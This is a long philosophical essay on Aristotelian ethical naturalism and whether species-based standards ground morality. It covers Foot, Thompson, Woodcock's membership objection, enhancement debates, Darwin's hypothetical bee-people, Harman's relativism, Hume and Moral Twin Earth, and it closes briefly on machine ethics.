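Jennifer Ryan Lockhart and Micah Lott defend life forms in *Are life forms real?* (2024), a reply to Lewens in *Synthese*. They think a natural-historical judgment is true when organisms have the parts and processes it describes, and that biologists find this out by looking. Some hard cases disappear if a judgment can describe a range. Sea otters have between 600,000 and a million hairs per square inch, so an otter with 900,000 lacks nothing. The human lifespan is presumably a range too. Its limits may be vague, but four years is plainly outside it, since a child of four has not finished growing.

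Lockhart and Lott treat the chimpanzee case as unfinished research. In 1999, primatologists could not say what part infanticide played in chimpanzee life, because the killings varied too much. In 2020, another team used 24 years of records from the Budongo Forest in Uganda to compare four explanations. If the killers wanted meat, for example, they should have eaten the whole body and killed male and female infants alike. The records best supported the explanation that a male kills an infant so that its mother stops producing milk and can conceive again sooner. The two primatologists therefore had evidence to look for that could settle their dispute.

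Lockhart and Lott also have a good reply to the projectivist. Lewens's embryologist begins with sperm and eggs, but nobody can identify a cell as a sperm without an idea of what it does in the life of some kind of animal. So she can't first observe organisms without life forms and then add the forms to make her work easier. Lewens could go further and say that organisms are projections too. Lockhart and Lott admit that Foot and Thompson may have no argument against this, but they think anyone who denies a real difference between a plant and a rock has the burden of proof.

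None of this helps Foot much with ethics. The Budongo study made progress because everyone could agree that reproduction was one of the ends, and it found that killing infants could serve that end. With human beings, people disagree about the ends themselves. Eckert complains that philosophers and scientists who try to unite ethics with the study of nature often underestimate how deeply people disagree about what counts as natural. More fieldwork will not resolve that disagreement if the two sides would describe the same observations differently.

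### Species with more than one sound type

Some moths that live on oaks produce two broods of caterpillars a year. The spring brood eats the tree's hanging flowers and grows knobbly and wrinkled like them. By summer the flowers have gone, so the second brood eats leaves and grows to look like twigs. What a caterpillar eats in its first three days determines its form. Neither form is defective, though a naturalist who had seen only the spring brood might think a twig-like caterpillar was deformed.

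Chrisoula Andreou (2006), in *Getting On in a Varied World*, uses this example from the anthropologist Sarah Blaffer Hrdy against Foot. Andreou imagines a two-legged mammal that grows up just or unjust depending on cues in infancy, where each character suits the conditions that produce it. Neither the just nor the unjust members of such a species are defective. Foot argued that human beings need justice because they depend on cooperation. Andreou points out that injustice may also have a part in human life, and if it does, both just and unjust people could be sound. She compares Foot's oversight to that of Aristotle, who assumed that the human form came in only one sound version and concluded that women were defective men.

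A single individual may also behave both ways without being defective. The ornithologist David Lack found that birds that try to rear every egg don't always raise the most chicks. A mother may drive a predator from the nest and then do nothing while an older chick kills the youngest. Andreou therefore thinks Foot was rash to call a lioness defective merely for neglecting a cub. Human beings may likewise be built for justice in some circumstances and injustice in others.

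To show how easily people's behaviour changes, Andreou cites a 1972 experiment in which 87.5 per cent of people who had just found a dime in a telephone booth helped a stranger pick up dropped papers, compared with 4 per cent of those who had not. Later researchers had trouble repeating this result. She also cites the Stanford prison experiment, in which students playing guards became cruel within days, but critics have since shown that the experimenters coached the guards. Her argument doesn't depend much on either study, because everyone knows that people are kind on some days and cruel on others. Foot could say that nearly all of us are defective, but Andreou's point is that Foot needs a reason to say so.

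Foot's defenders can partly answer Andreou. She tests traits by survival and reproduction alone, while Hursthouse also tests whether they help the group function well. An unjust type that prospers by cheating the just would fail that further test. But a type that was ruthless only in famines, when its ruthlessness kept the group alive, might pass. Andreou has shown that we can't infer that injustice is a defect just from the fact that human beings need justice. She doesn't claim to have shown that any immoral human type is sound, and she leaves open whether sociopaths are such a type.

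If Martians came in two types, learning that a stranger was a Martian wouldn't tell us which standard to judge them by. The confidence trickster who claimed to have found a way of living with its own virtues could now claim to have been born to live that way.

### Woodcock's mutants

The moths' two forms exist side by side, but species also change over time. Woodcock, who used the friendly wookies to challenge Foot's view, thinks it faces two more problems, one involving mutants and the other a murderer. At some point in our evolution, an individual was born with more capacity for sympathy than was characteristic of her kind. Suppose her descendants flourished until everyone was like her. She seems to have been defective by the standard of her own time, even though we count the same trait as a natural good in ourselves. The same goes for the first peacock with a bright tail.

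Foot seems to have accepted that the standards for a species hold for a particular time. She compared her judgments about species to stills from the moving picture of evolution. Woodcock thinks this gives the wrong result when a mutation is plainly useful. Foot's followers also can't say that every useful mutation is good, because they hold that a creature does well by living well as the kind of thing it is, rather than by surviving in any way it can.

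A mutant meerkat that gives a louder alarm call is an easy case, because it does better what meerkats already do. The first vervet monkey to give a special call for eagles is a harder case, because it had found a new way of living. An early emu with smaller wings than its parents is also a harder case.

As Woodcock reads them, Foot's defenders avoid the problem by saying that facts about a population never fix the standard on their own. Naturalists bring a conception of the life form to what they observe, and they can revise it. The emu's small wings are a defect if we think of emus as flying birds, but a sensible saving of resources if we think of them as flightless. On this view, Woodcock says, we set the standard ourselves.

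The mutants may be less of a problem than this suggests. Under Thompson's rule, an individual is defective if it lacks something its kind has. If the first vervet with a call for eagles could still give the general alarm, it lacked nothing. The sympathetic ancestor was defective only if her sympathy interfered with something her kind needed to do, such as driving off rivals. The emu did lose something, but Foot could say that it was both a poor flier and a forerunner of good runners.

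### The Great Red Dragon

Francis Dolarhyde, the murderer in Thomas Harris's novel *Red Dragon* (1981), believes he is turning into a figure from a painting by William Blake. He kills families so that they can witness the change. He tells one victim he has become "Other and More than a man", and he thinks killing people matters no more than killing slugs.

Woodcock argues that Foot's defenders can no longer give the obvious reply, that Dolarhyde is a deluded human with human genes and a human body. To answer the case of the mutants, they said that biological facts don't determine the standard, and that it depends partly on how we interpret ourselves. But Dolarhyde interprets himself as a dragon, and thinks killing humans is characteristic of dragons, as killing hyenas is of lions.

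Someone who asks "Why be human?" may accept that she is human and want a reason to live up to the human standard. Foot's defenders have tried to give her one. Dolarhyde, however, denies that the standard applies to him. A constitutivist can ignore what species Dolarhyde thinks he is, because he still deliberates, but an Aristotelian can't.

Woodcock combines his cases into a trilemma, which he calls the membership objection:

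- If biology alone determines what a species is characteristically like, then mutants with valuable new traits are defective.
- If the standard comes from rational agency, Aristotelian naturalism becomes Kantian ethics with an unnecessary story about species.
- If we are the authors of our life form, Dolarhyde can write himself out of it.

Aristotelians could accept the third result and say that their norms bind only those who identify as human. Woodcock thinks most would find this too weak. Foot wanted to say that even a committed Nazi was wrong, whatever he thought of himself.

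Woodcock expects defenders to answer that we discover life forms rather than choose them. Groll and Lott say that learning about a life form takes fieldwork. An anonymous referee suggested to Woodcock that there is also a division of labour. On this view, we rely on trained biologists to tell us how the alpine pika, a small relative of the rabbit, lives, and Dolarhyde is not the right sort of specialist to say what his own life form requires. Woodcock replies that defenders still need to give an account of norms that are both discoverable by observation and trustworthy as moral guidance.

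Woodcock conflates which kind someone belongs to with what is characteristic of that kind, and the answer works better if we separate them. Understanding what is characteristic of bobcats takes interpretation, but it doesn't follow that a bobcat's membership of its species is open to interpretation. For Thompson, membership depends on descent. Dolarhyde had human parents, so he is human, however he interprets himself. The same is true of the habitual liar who called herself a "shmuman". She may have a theory about what human beings are like, and it may even be right, but she can't leave the species by calling herself something else.

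This reply meets only half of Woodcock's demand. It shows that human norms apply to Dolarhyde, but not that those norms forbid murder. To show that, Foot needs her argument about what human beings must be able to expect from one another. The reply also has an awkward implication for the husband. If a laboratory made him from raw materials, he has no human ancestors and so isn't human, even though he has spent twenty years paying taxes and sitting up with sick children. If he instead became human by living a human life, then a wookie that grew up in a human town would be human too, which most defenders of the life-form view would be reluctant to accept.

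### Human nature as a limit

People also propose to change human beings on purpose. In these debates, "enhancement" usually means using biomedicine to improve human form or functioning beyond what health requires, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Enhancement*. The same drug can be treatment for one patient and enhancement for another. Groll and Lott mention proposals to alter people so that they cope better with a warmer planet, and to strengthen their moral motivation so that they care more about future generations.

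In *Our Posthuman Future* (2002), the political scientist Francis Fukuyama argues that human nature should limit such projects. He defines human nature as the behaviour and characteristics that are typical of our species because of our genes. He thinks people have equal rights because they share something essential, which he calls Factor X. It is the way reason, language, emotion and other capacities come together in a whole human being, rather than any single one of them. If engineers made some people very different from the rest, people might stop believing that all are equal.

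Jürgen Habermas has a different worry in *The Future of Human Nature* (2003). He fears that a girl whose parents chose her genes to make her musical could not see herself as the sole author of her life or as the equal of those who designed her. If her parents had instead pushed her to play the violin, she could have argued with them and eventually given it up, but she had no chance to contest a genetic decision made before she existed. Habermas accepts interventions against severe disease, because parents can presume that their child would agree to them.

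Habermas's argument depends less than Fukuyama's on what human beings are like. A child with randomly assigned genes didn't choose them either, but no one else chose them for her. The argument would also apply to Martians who designed their children, provided that Martians wanted to direct their own lives. Its weakness is that talent doesn't compel anybody to use it. A girl designed to be musical can still give up the violin, and she might resent her parents more if they had refused her a talent they could easily have given.

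Allen Buchanan denies that human nature can set the limit. In *Beyond Humanity?* (2011), he counts a trait as part of human nature if most mature humans have it, education and training can't easily remove it, and it helps to explain how humans behave and how they differ from other animals. By this definition, human nature includes both good and bad traits. Some evolutionary biologists think it includes a bias against outsiders. If reducing that bias would prevent wars, the fact that it is natural is no reason to keep it. Buchanan compares human nature to a canvas. A painter has to fit her picture to the canvas she has, but its size is no reason to refuse a different one.

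Fukuyama's best answer is that our good and bad traits are connected. He thinks that people who felt no special attachment to their own group would not be loyal to their friends, and that people without aggression could not defend themselves. Buchanan recommends changing the bad traits only if this doesn't endanger the good ones. To that extent, they disagree about how human psychology works, and caution is reasonable until somebody knows. But if an engineer could reduce hostility to strangers and leave loyalty untouched, Fukuyama's answer would give us no reason to stop her.

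Groll and Lott think Buchanan is right about human nature as he defines it but has overlooked human form, the human life form in Thompson's sense. They argue that his definition already relies on human form, because to find out what mature humans are like, we need to know what counts as maturing. We can't learn this from frequencies, just as we can't learn from them how many legs the armadillo has. The small-brained birds around Chernobyl would still be stunted even if radiation covered the Earth and every bird were like them. Groll and Lott also imagine that 90 per cent of adults have an incurable heart defect that makes them nap at three every afternoon. Buchanan's definition would count this as part of human nature, but it is not part of human form, because it is a defect.

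Groll and Lott say the same of the bias against outsiders. Calling it a bias implies that something is wrong with how people judge. Human form therefore contains only what is good in human beings, and if a change would damage some part of it, that is a reason against the change. But this reply achieves little against Buchanan, because we had to know that the bias was a fault before we could exclude it, and that is the judgment Buchanan wanted us to make. Groll and Lott admit that the concept of human form can't guide decisions until someone specifies what it contains. They think their position, if anything, modestly favours enhancement, since a change might improve human form as well as damage it.

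Kirkham (2013), in *Transcending Our Biology*, gives appeals to nature a similarly modest role. She thinks that in virtue ethics, saying "that's unnatural" can start a discussion about what sort of beings we are and what living well would be for us, and that critics are wrong to read it as an attempt to end the discussion. Lewens, in an earlier paper on enhancement (2012), would rather avoid the phrase "human nature". He says the only version of the idea that biology supports covers whatever our species is reliably disposed to do, which has already changed many times. Powell (2012), in *Human nature and respect for the evolutionarily given*, replies that the same facts about evolution also undermine critics of enhancement who speak of a "given" biological potential that culture can distort.

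Buchanan seems right that we can't reject a change just because it would alter human nature. But some changes also alter what is good for the person who undergoes them, so we can't judge them just by counting their benefits. Suppose a company breeds workers who never want friends and are content to sort parcels alone. By ordinary human standards, the first generation lacks something important. But if life forms change as populations do, their descendants might eventually count as healthy members of a new kind. The more completely the company changed its workers, the less we could say was wrong with them. Habermas could still object to how they came about, but we would also like to be able to say that they are missing something.

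### The species norm

Nussbaum's species norm would let us say so, at least about the first generation. In *Frontiers of Justice* (2006), she argues that justice requires giving every creature a real opportunity for the kind of life that is good for its species. The norm includes only capabilities worth having, such as bodily health, play, affiliation with others and practical reason, so it is not a statistical average. It sets a threshold that each individual should be able to reach. *Human Nature and the Transhuman* (2023) argues that this approach can set limits on transforming humanity without the appeal to repugnance that the bioethicist Leon Kass relied on.

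Nussbaum discusses Sesha, the daughter of the philosopher Eva Kittay. Sesha has severe physical and cognitive disabilities and can't speak, though she loves music and her family. A chimpanzee might have comparable mental abilities and lack nothing it needs. Nussbaum thinks Sesha's condition is a misfortune because the only life open to her is a human one. She can't live among chimpanzees, and people need language and practical reason to do many of the things that matter in a human community. Nussbaum thinks doctors should give Sesha these capabilities if that becomes possible. Until then, others should secure as many of them as possible for her, through guardians if necessary.

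In *The Ethics of Killing* (2002), Jeff McMahan argues against judging how well off an individual is by comparing it with the norm for its species. He imagines Superchimp, a chimpanzee that receives a treatment early in life and grows up with human-level intelligence. Later, it loses these powers and becomes an ordinary chimpanzee again. It now meets the norm for chimpanzees, but it seems to have suffered a terrible loss, much as a human being would if they fell to the same level.

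A defender of the species norm can agree that Superchimp has been harmed. To be harmed is to end up worse off than one would otherwise have been, which can happen to someone still well above any threshold. A thief harms a millionaire even if he leaves her with plenty. The norm is meant to set the minimum a creature needs to live a decent life, so Superchimp could have suffered a great harm without falling below what justice requires.

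This is a fair answer about the loss, but it doesn't help with Superchimp's life before the loss. Suppose a zoo gives Superchimp plenty of fruit, room to climb and the company of other chimpanzees. A chimpanzee needs these things, so the species norm seems to imply that the zoo has treated it justly. Yet Superchimp has nobody to talk to and nothing to read. If we say it needs conversation and books because of what it can now understand, we are judging it by its own capacities, which is how McMahan thinks we should judge every creature.

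Under McMahan's alternative, how unfortunate someone is depends on her own psychological capacities and potential. Sesha never had the potential for speech, so she is no more unfortunate in lacking it than a chimpanzee is. Many people find this harder to accept than anything the species norm implies about Superchimp. McMahan can reply that we should still help Sesha because her life can go better or worse, but he can't say that she has been deprived of a life that was properly hers.

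Groll and Lott's view of identity suggests another answer. They consider whether an animal might be better off as a different kind of creature, and say that a radical enough change would produce a different individual. The same individual survives only if its form stays stable enough. On this view, either the treatment replaced one animal with another, or the clever chimpanzee was living a chimpanzee's life all along. Neither seems right, since Superchimp might remember being small and frightened before the treatment, and might dread the day it could no longer understand its own diary.

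We could combine the two approaches by using a creature's capacities to decide what it needs now, and the life of those around it to decide when a missing capacity is a misfortune. Nussbaum judged Sesha by a human standard partly because Sesha lives among human beings. The same reason would apply to the company's parcel-sorters if they lived in an ordinary town, where people need friends to find work, recover from illness and bring up children. It would also explain how treating nearly all chimpanzees could disadvantage the few left untreated. Those few would not have changed, and left to themselves in a forest they would need nothing new. But if the treated chimpanzees fenced off the fruit trees and put up signs, being unable to read would be a serious disadvantage.

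## Whether a cruel or cold nature would make cruelty good

The company that bred workers to want no friends could also breed guards who enjoyed frightening prisoners. Among their distant descendants, a guard who pitied a prisoner might be the defective one. Evolution could also produce such a species.

### Darwin's bees

Charles Darwin argued in *The Descent of Man* (1871) that a social animal with an intellect like ours would not necessarily have exactly our moral sense. Just as animals find very different things beautiful, they might have a sense of right and wrong that led them to behave very differently. As an extreme case, he imagined people raised under the same conditions as hive-bees. Worker bees drive their brothers out of the hive to die before winter, and a queen kills her rivals. Darwin had hardly any doubt that the unmarried women would "think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers",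 and that mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters.

He thought such people would have a conscience. On his theory, conscience arises when someone looks back on a brief impulse that overcame a more lasting social instinct. A sister who hid her brother out of sudden pity would feel remorse later, when the pity had faded but her attachment to the hive remained.

The Irish philosopher Frances Power Cobbe replied in an article the same year. According to the Darwin Correspondence Project, Darwin argued that the killings would be for the good of the bee community, whereas Cobbe thought his reasoning did away with moral principles. She objected that being right is different from being useful to a community. If conscience only reflects what has long been useful, any cruelty could become right by being useful for long enough.

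Darwin, though, said only what the sisters would think, not that they would be correct. We can accept his prediction and still believe they are mistaken, just as we believe people who burned witches were mistaken. But Cobbe had good reason to worry, because Darwin explained human conscience in the same way. If the sisters feel bound to kill because it is useful to the hive, and we feel bound not to because that is useful to the tribe, we need some further reason to trust our feelings over theirs.

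Cobbe had found such a reason in Kant, and according to a note to her *Agnostic morality* (1883), she persuaded Darwin to read him. Darwin was struck that Kant was "looking exclusively into his own mind", while he himself looked at the moral sense from outside. Thompson is closer to Kant here, since he thinks we know from within that justice belongs to sound human reasoning. But one of the sisters could look into her own mind and find, with the same groundless confidence, that sound reasoning requires her to kill her brother.

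Alison Stone explains in *Frances Power Cobbe* that Cobbe began to give the emotions, especially sympathy, more moral weight when she answered Darwin. This gave her a better account of why cruelty repels us, but it also made the sisters harder to correct, since they may feel no sympathy for their brothers.

### Harman's aliens

The sisters at least have duties to one another. Gilbert Harman (2015), in *Una defensa del relativismo moral*, the Spanish edition of his 1975 paper "Moral Relativism Defended", imagines intelligent visitors from space who care nothing for human life or happiness. The fact that an action would hurt one of us gives them no reason to avoid it. Harman thinks it would be odd to say that they ought not to hurt us or that it would be wrong of them to attack. We would fight them and call them terrible enemies, but that is a different kind of judgment from saying that they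 acted wrongly.

He calls the judgments that don't fit the aliens "inner judgments". To say that someone ought to do something implies that she has a reason to do it, and Harman assumes that reasons come from a person's own goals, desires or intentions. He therefore treats the moral "ought" as a relation between four things:

Ought (*A*, *D*, *C*, *M*)

This means roughly that, given agent *A*'s motivating attitudes *M* and considerations *C*, the best reasons favour *A*'s doing *D*. Speakers usually leave out *M* because they assume the agent shares their attitudes, but they can't assume this about the aliens.

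Harman's human examples are more controversial. A contented employee of Murder, Incorporated has learned since childhood to respect the "family" and despise everyone else. His employers send him to kill a bank manager named Bernard J. Ortcutt. Harman thinks it would be a misuse of language to say that this man ought not to kill Ortcutt, since nothing we could say about Ortcutt would carry any weight with him. Harman also thinks that "it was wrong of Hitler to order the extermination of the Jews" sounds too weak. He compares Hitler with an imaginary Stalin who dreaded killing millions and went ahead only because he believed the alternative was even worse. It sounds natural to say that this Stalin ought not to have done it, although his crimes were enormous too, so the enormity of Hitler's crime does not seem to explain why the sentence about him sounds weak. Harman concludes that Hitler, unlike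 this Stalin, seems to be beyond the reach of the relevant moral considerations.

We can still say that it is terrible that the aliens kill people, and that it ought not to happen. Harman restricts his relativism to inner judgments, and he neither asserts nor denies that some moralities are objectively better than others. In *What Is Moral Relativism?*, he defines a related view, normative moral relativism, roughly as the claim that different agents can be subject to different ultimate moral demands.

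This description of the aliens may not be fair, however. In *Relativism, Truth, and Testing*, Harman recalls asking students about invulnerable Martians who have no reason at all to spare human beings. Some students agree at once that it would not be wrong of these Martians to harm us. Others say it would be wrong, but withdraw this when he reminds them that the Martians have no reason to refrain. A third group object that they thought he meant no self-interested reason, and that they can't see how the Martians could lack a moral one.

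Harman uses these answers to test whether a student is intuitively a relativist. The third group has also found a weakness in the example, because a storyteller can decide what a character wants but not always what he has reason to do. A man in a story who doesn't care about the lump on his neck may still have a reason to see a doctor. Harman acknowledges that he is assuming, not proving, that rationality alone can't supply such reasons.

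Foot once held a view of this kind, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that she changed her mind about whether moral judgments necessarily supply reasons for action. On her later view, Ortcutt's killer has a reason to spare him, whatever the killer wants, because the killer is a human being and sound human reasoning takes account of other people's lives. This is an important advantage over Harman's view, but it depends on the killer being human, so the later Foot can say no more about the aliens than Harman does.

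### Millgram's charge

In judging the killer, Foot also assumes that human nature supports Ortcutt. Elijah Millgram (2009) thinks Aristotelians reach agreeable conclusions by leaving out the disagreeable facts about us. He calls this the Pollyanna Problem, after the heroine of a children's novel who finds something to be glad about in everything. People keep promises and nurse the sick, but the cynic who proposed that human beings cheat strangers could point out that they have also raided their neighbours and kept slaves throughout recorded history.

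Woodcock discusses Millgram's use of the Wason selection task. In one version, four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and the rule is that any card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. To test the rule, you must turn over the A and the 7. Most people don't turn over the 7. They do much better when the rule concerns who is old enough to drink beer, perhaps because they are used to looking for cheats. If the way humans characteristically reason sets the standard for human reasoning, then leaving the 7 unturned seems not to be a mistake. Aristotelians will say that it is still a mistake, but they must then explain why logic can correct our nature when nothing outside our nature can correct our ethics.

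In earlier work, Woodcock turned the problem into a dilemma for Foot. Either she takes human nature as it is and has to approve of some repugnant things, or she excludes them by relying on a moral standard that doesn't come from nature. Jessy Jordan accepts that Foot relies on a standard that doesn't come from what is empirically typical of humans, but thinks this would matter only if Foot were trying to establish a substantive conception of human goodness, which Jordan thinks she was not.

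Jordan's reading of Foot may well be right, but it makes her theory less useful here. A visitor among the bee-people wants to know whether the sisters' duty is real, and she can't find out from a theory that isn't meant to establish what is good. Richard Kim, whom Woodcock quotes, thinks naturalism has an advantage over relying on intuition because it guards against wishful thinking by testing theory against observation. On Jordan's reading, Foot would have to give up much of that advantage.

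A more promising answer admits the bad traits and looks for better ones alongside them. The ancient Chinese philosopher Mencius thought that anyone who suddenly saw a child about to fall into a well would feel alarm and pity, and not because they wanted to please the child's parents. He compared such feelings to sprouts, which grow into virtues if people tend them and wither if they don't. On this view, human beings can be good by nature even if most of them turn out badly. But this assumes that the sprouts can all grow together. According to Andreou, Hursthouse holds that human nature is "harmonious", in that natural goodness and flourishing go together. Bernard Williams doubted this. He thought the rapid growth of culture had left human beings something of a mess, so that no way of life was likely to satisfy them completely.

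Mencius also said that anyone without the feeling of pity is not human. The bee-people might agree that they are not human. Their children may have a sprout of devotion to the hive where ours have a sprout of pity, and good teachers among them would tend it.

### Could a species live by cruelty?

Thompson would accept this result, since he is willing to confess to immoralism about the Martians. The result doesn't require humans to stand by. Suppose a human anthropologist is living among the bee-people and a terrified young man asks her to hide him from his sisters. Human kindness gives her a reason to hide him, whatever bee-people ought to do. But she can't say that his sisters are acting badly, and if one of them helps her, she must say that this sister is defective.

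The anthropologist may find it hard to say what is so bad about the killing. Harman can call it a terrible thing to happen. But Foot argued in "Utilitarianism and the Virtues" (1985) that we really understand talk of good and bad states of affairs only from the standpoint of particular virtues, such as benevolence. On her view, to call the young man's death terrible is roughly to say that a benevolent person would want to prevent it. The anthropologist would want to prevent it, but this view makes the badness of his death depend on the virtues of a species that might never have met him.

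Most Aristotelians would rather deny that a social and rational species could live by cruelty. They are partly right, because parents who enjoyed tormenting infants would raise few of them, and hunters who liked watching one another bleed would not hunt together for long. A cold species, whose members were merely indifferent to suffering, would have fewer difficulties. Its members could keep agreements out of prudence and look after the sick because they needed their labour.

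But the bee-people are neither chaotic nor stupid. They can explain that the winter stores won't feed everyone, that brothers eat without gathering, and that every family follows the same rule. Hursthouse could object that a group functions well only if it helps its members, including the brothers, to survive and enjoy their lives. This is a good objection, but she also counts the continuance of the species as an end. If sparing the brothers would starve the hive, these ends conflict, and she gives no fixed ranking of them.

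Human societies have also managed to combine loyalty with cruelty. The Spartans trained their sons to be devoted to one another while living off the labour of the helots, a conquered people they held in subjection for centuries. Plutarch cites Aristotle as saying that Spartan magistrates declared war on the helots every year, so that anyone could kill one without religious guilt. A defender of the social argument can say that the Spartans didn't flourish, because they lived in fear of revolt. That seems true, but they were afraid because the helots were numerous and strong, and masters of Hume's weak creatures would have no reason to fear revolt.

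Another possible defence is that cruelty towards some beings leads to cruelty towards others. Kant thought that people who are cruel to animals become harder towards human beings. Perhaps they do, but this is a fact about human temperament. If an alien had one set of feelings for its own kind and a separate set for everyone else, it could torture prisoners and still be gentle with its children.

### A life form that can last

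Aristotelians can also appeal to the idea of a life form itself. A natural history describes how a kind of creature keeps going from one generation to the next, so it can't include a way of life that would lead to extinction if every member followed it. Suppose someone claims that mute swans pair for life and that each pair lays only one egg in its lifetime. We can reject this claim without observing any swans, because even if every egg produced an adult, each generation would be half the size of the last and the swans would die out.

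The description also has to fit the dangers of the creature's usual surroundings. If one frog egg in a thousand survives, a pair must produce about two thousand eggs to replace itself, and a description in which they lay only two is wrong. Two eggs might be enough in a pond without predators, so the sustainability requirement tests a whole description, not each statement in it.

For a rational species, this requirement can have moral consequences. People know that their actions now may affect whether there are people in a thousand years, so a way of life that predictably ends in nuclear war can't be sound for them, however well it suits the present generation. A warlike species with nuclear weapons would have the same reason to change.

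However, cruelty passes the test if it is stable. Honeybees have killed their brothers for millions of years and survived. The test might even favour the killing, if the hive could not get through the winter while feeding them. It also doesn't protect members of other species. Parasitic wasps lay their eggs in living caterpillars, which the young then eat, and this does not harm the wasps' way of life as long as there are enough caterpillars. Rational predators who ate human beings would have a reason not to eat us all, but they could avoid running out by farming us.

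The social argument has the same limitation. Foot's point about sleeping safely among strangers sets a standard for human strangers, since they are part of the human way of life. If the stranger is a Martian, we need its restraint just as much, but our needs don't determine what is sound in Martians. The same is true of a Martian asleep in a human camp, whose needs don't determine what is sound in humans. Its best protection is that humans tend to pity whatever appears to suffer, which is a fortunate fact about our temperament.

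### Approving of cruelty

Hume built his ethics on that fact. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), he explains moral approval as follows.

1. When we see signs of a feeling in someone, or things that usually cause it, we form an idea of the feeling. The idea can become so lively that we begin to have the feeling ourselves. Hume calls this sympathy.
2. Through sympathy, we are pleased by traits that are useful or agreeable to their possessor or to others, and pained by traits that do harm.
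3. We correct for our own position by considering how a person affects those around him. Hume says that a man may love his faithful servant more than he loves Marcus Brutus, whom he knows only from history, without thinking the servant's character more admirable.
4. The pleasure we take in a character from this common point of view is moral approval, and the traits that produce it are virtues.

A creature without sympathy would never get beyond the first step. In the *Enquiry*, Hume also considers a worse case, an absolutely malicious creature, and says its sentiments would be the reverse of ours. It would presumably be pleased by a murderer's skill and pained by a nurse's patience. In 1740 he wrote to Francis Hutcheson, who also based morality on sentiment, that he wished he could avoid concluding that morality "regards only human nature and human life". He added that reason is the same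 in all rational beings, but that we can learn only from experience whether their sentiments are the same.

There are two ways to turn Hume's account into a claim about what "good" means, with different results for cruel species. On the flexible version, a trait is good in a species if its own members would approve of it from a common point of view, so cruelty is good among Hume's malicious creatures. On the fixed version, a trait is good in any species if human beings, as we actually are, would approve of it from that point of view, so the malicious creatures are vicious whether or not they approve of cruelty.

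Suppose that a chemical leaks into the world's water tonight, and by tomorrow everyone approves, after calm reflection, of tormenting lonely people. The flexible version implies that tormenting them will then be good. On the fixed version, the responses that count are the ones we have now, so it will still be bad, which is the answer almost everyone wants.

But the malicious creatures can fix the reference of their word in the same way. Their "good" would refer to whatever they actually approve of, and they would be right to say that our kindness is not good in their sense. If the chemical had leaked into our water ten thousand years ago, our word would have a different reference too. Fixing the reference prevents a future corruption of our responses from changing what is good, but it doesn't show that our responses were right to begin with.

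Simon Blackburn, a contemporary follower of Hume, tries to avoid choosing. He thinks that moral judgments express our attitudes rather than describe them. On this view, anyone who says "cruelty would be good if we all approved of it" is endorsing cruelty in that imagined situation, and someone who hates cruelty will refuse to do that. This neatly explains why we reject the flexible version. It also lets us call the malicious creatures wrong, though they can call us wrong with the same confidence.

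### Moral Twin Earth

Fixed reference is an idea from the philosophy of language, and some naturalists have hoped that it could make moral facts as solid as chemical ones. In 1975, Hilary Putnam imagined Twin Earth, where the clear liquid in the rivers is a compound he called XYZ instead of H₂O, though the inhabitants call it "water". He argued that our word refers to H₂O and theirs to XYZ, even among people who know no chemistry, because each word refers to the stuff its users have actually dealt with.

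Richard Boyd, in "How to Be a Moral Realist" (1988), applies the same approach to "good". Roughly, a word refers to a property if the property affects people in ways that tend to make what they say with the word more accurate over time. Boyd thinks that "good" refers to a cluster of things that meet human needs, such as friendship, cooperation, love and control over one's own life. In favourable conditions, these things support one another, as the functions of a healthy body do. People can be badly wrong about what is good and gradually learn better, for example by finding out what slavery does to those who live under it.

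Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons (1991), in "New Wave Moral Realism Meets Moral Twin Earth", reply by imagining a planet whose people, our twins, differ from us in temperament. The twins use "good" and "right" as we do, to assess actions and decide what to do. But they feel guilt more readily and intensely than humans do, and sympathy less. As a result, different properties have guided the use of moral words on the two planets. Horgan and Timmons suppose that the consequences of actions guide human usage, while principles that hold even when breaking them would do more good guide the twins' usage.

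Imagine a ship with a mixed crew and three doses of a medicine. The captain has promised all three to Ana, who needs them all to live. Then three others fall ill, each of whom needs only one dose. A human doctor says it is right to break the promise and save the three. A twin doctor, who could never forgive himself for betraying Ana, says it is not right. If Boyd's account of reference is correct, the argument runs like this:

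1. "Right" refers to whatever property guides its use over time.
2. One property has guided human usage and another has guided twin usage.
3. So the two doctors are talking about different properties, and both may be speaking the truth.
4. But they disagree about whether it is right to break the promise.
5. So Boyd's account is mistaken.

We can test the fourth step, which is the important one, by supposing that everyone knows all the relevant facts. If a human chemist says that a glass contains no water and a twin chemist says it does, they can stop arguing once they know about XYZ, because they can call the two liquids "our water" and "your water". Harman makes the same point about motion. Someone sitting still on Earth is moving relative to Jill on Saturn, and nobody need argue over whether he is really moving. But the two doctors would still disagree after a linguist told them that their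 words refer to different properties. Each was using "right" to say what should happen to the medicine, and they still have to decide whether to give it to Ana.

A naturalist may answer that the two words refer to the same property. Twins, like humans, need to rely on promises and survive illness. Perhaps what meets these needs has guided the use of both words, while too much guilt has distorted the twins' judgment or too much sympathy has distorted ours. One doctor would then be mistaken, and better inquiry could show which. This reply works well if humans and twins have the same needs, but Horgan and Timmons can change the example so that their needs differ. If a broken promise made twins physically ill for years, it would be much less clear that either doctor had made a mistake.

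David Merli (2002) suggests that the doctors could disagree about what to do without disagreeing about what is right. They can want incompatible things done with the same box of medicine even if they use "right" to refer to different properties. David Copp (2000) argues that "right" could be a good translation of the twins' word even if the two differ in reference, so our readiness to translate it that way proves little. These replies explain why the argument on the ship continues. But if the doctors' most serious disagreement is about what to do, learning what "right" refers to would not help them resolve it. Harman mentions that a relativist could add a vocabulary for assessing other people's claims by her own framework. She could then say that the twin is wrong, though the twin could say the same of her.

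Janice Dowell (2016) doubts that the thought experiment is evidence of anything. Speaking English makes people good judges of what English words mean, but it gives them no special insight into a language that nobody has ever spoken. This is a fair reason not to trust our impression that "right" means the same on both planets. We have better reason to expect the doctors to go on arguing, because people who have to share a ship and a box of medicine generally do.

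Aristotelian naturalists face a version of this problem too. The anthropologist and the knife-carrying sister could each be right about her own kind's reasons, just as the human and Martian ambassadors could. But the young man will either be killed that day or not, and the two women seem to disagree about which should happen.

### When the speaker is a machine

Lu (2026), in *Meta-ethics and AI*, considers what would happen to such theories if machines acquired their own ethics, rather than rules imposed by engineers. For this, Lu says, a machine must work out for itself which moral principles to follow, intend to act on them, and be able to revise them when it finds that they conflict. Lu compares this distinction to the difference between Deep Blue and AlphaGo. People explained Deep Blue's victory at chess by its huge searches and the rules its designers had supplied. AlphaGo and its successors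 found new strategies that professional Go players later studied, so it was more natural to credit them with some understanding of the game.

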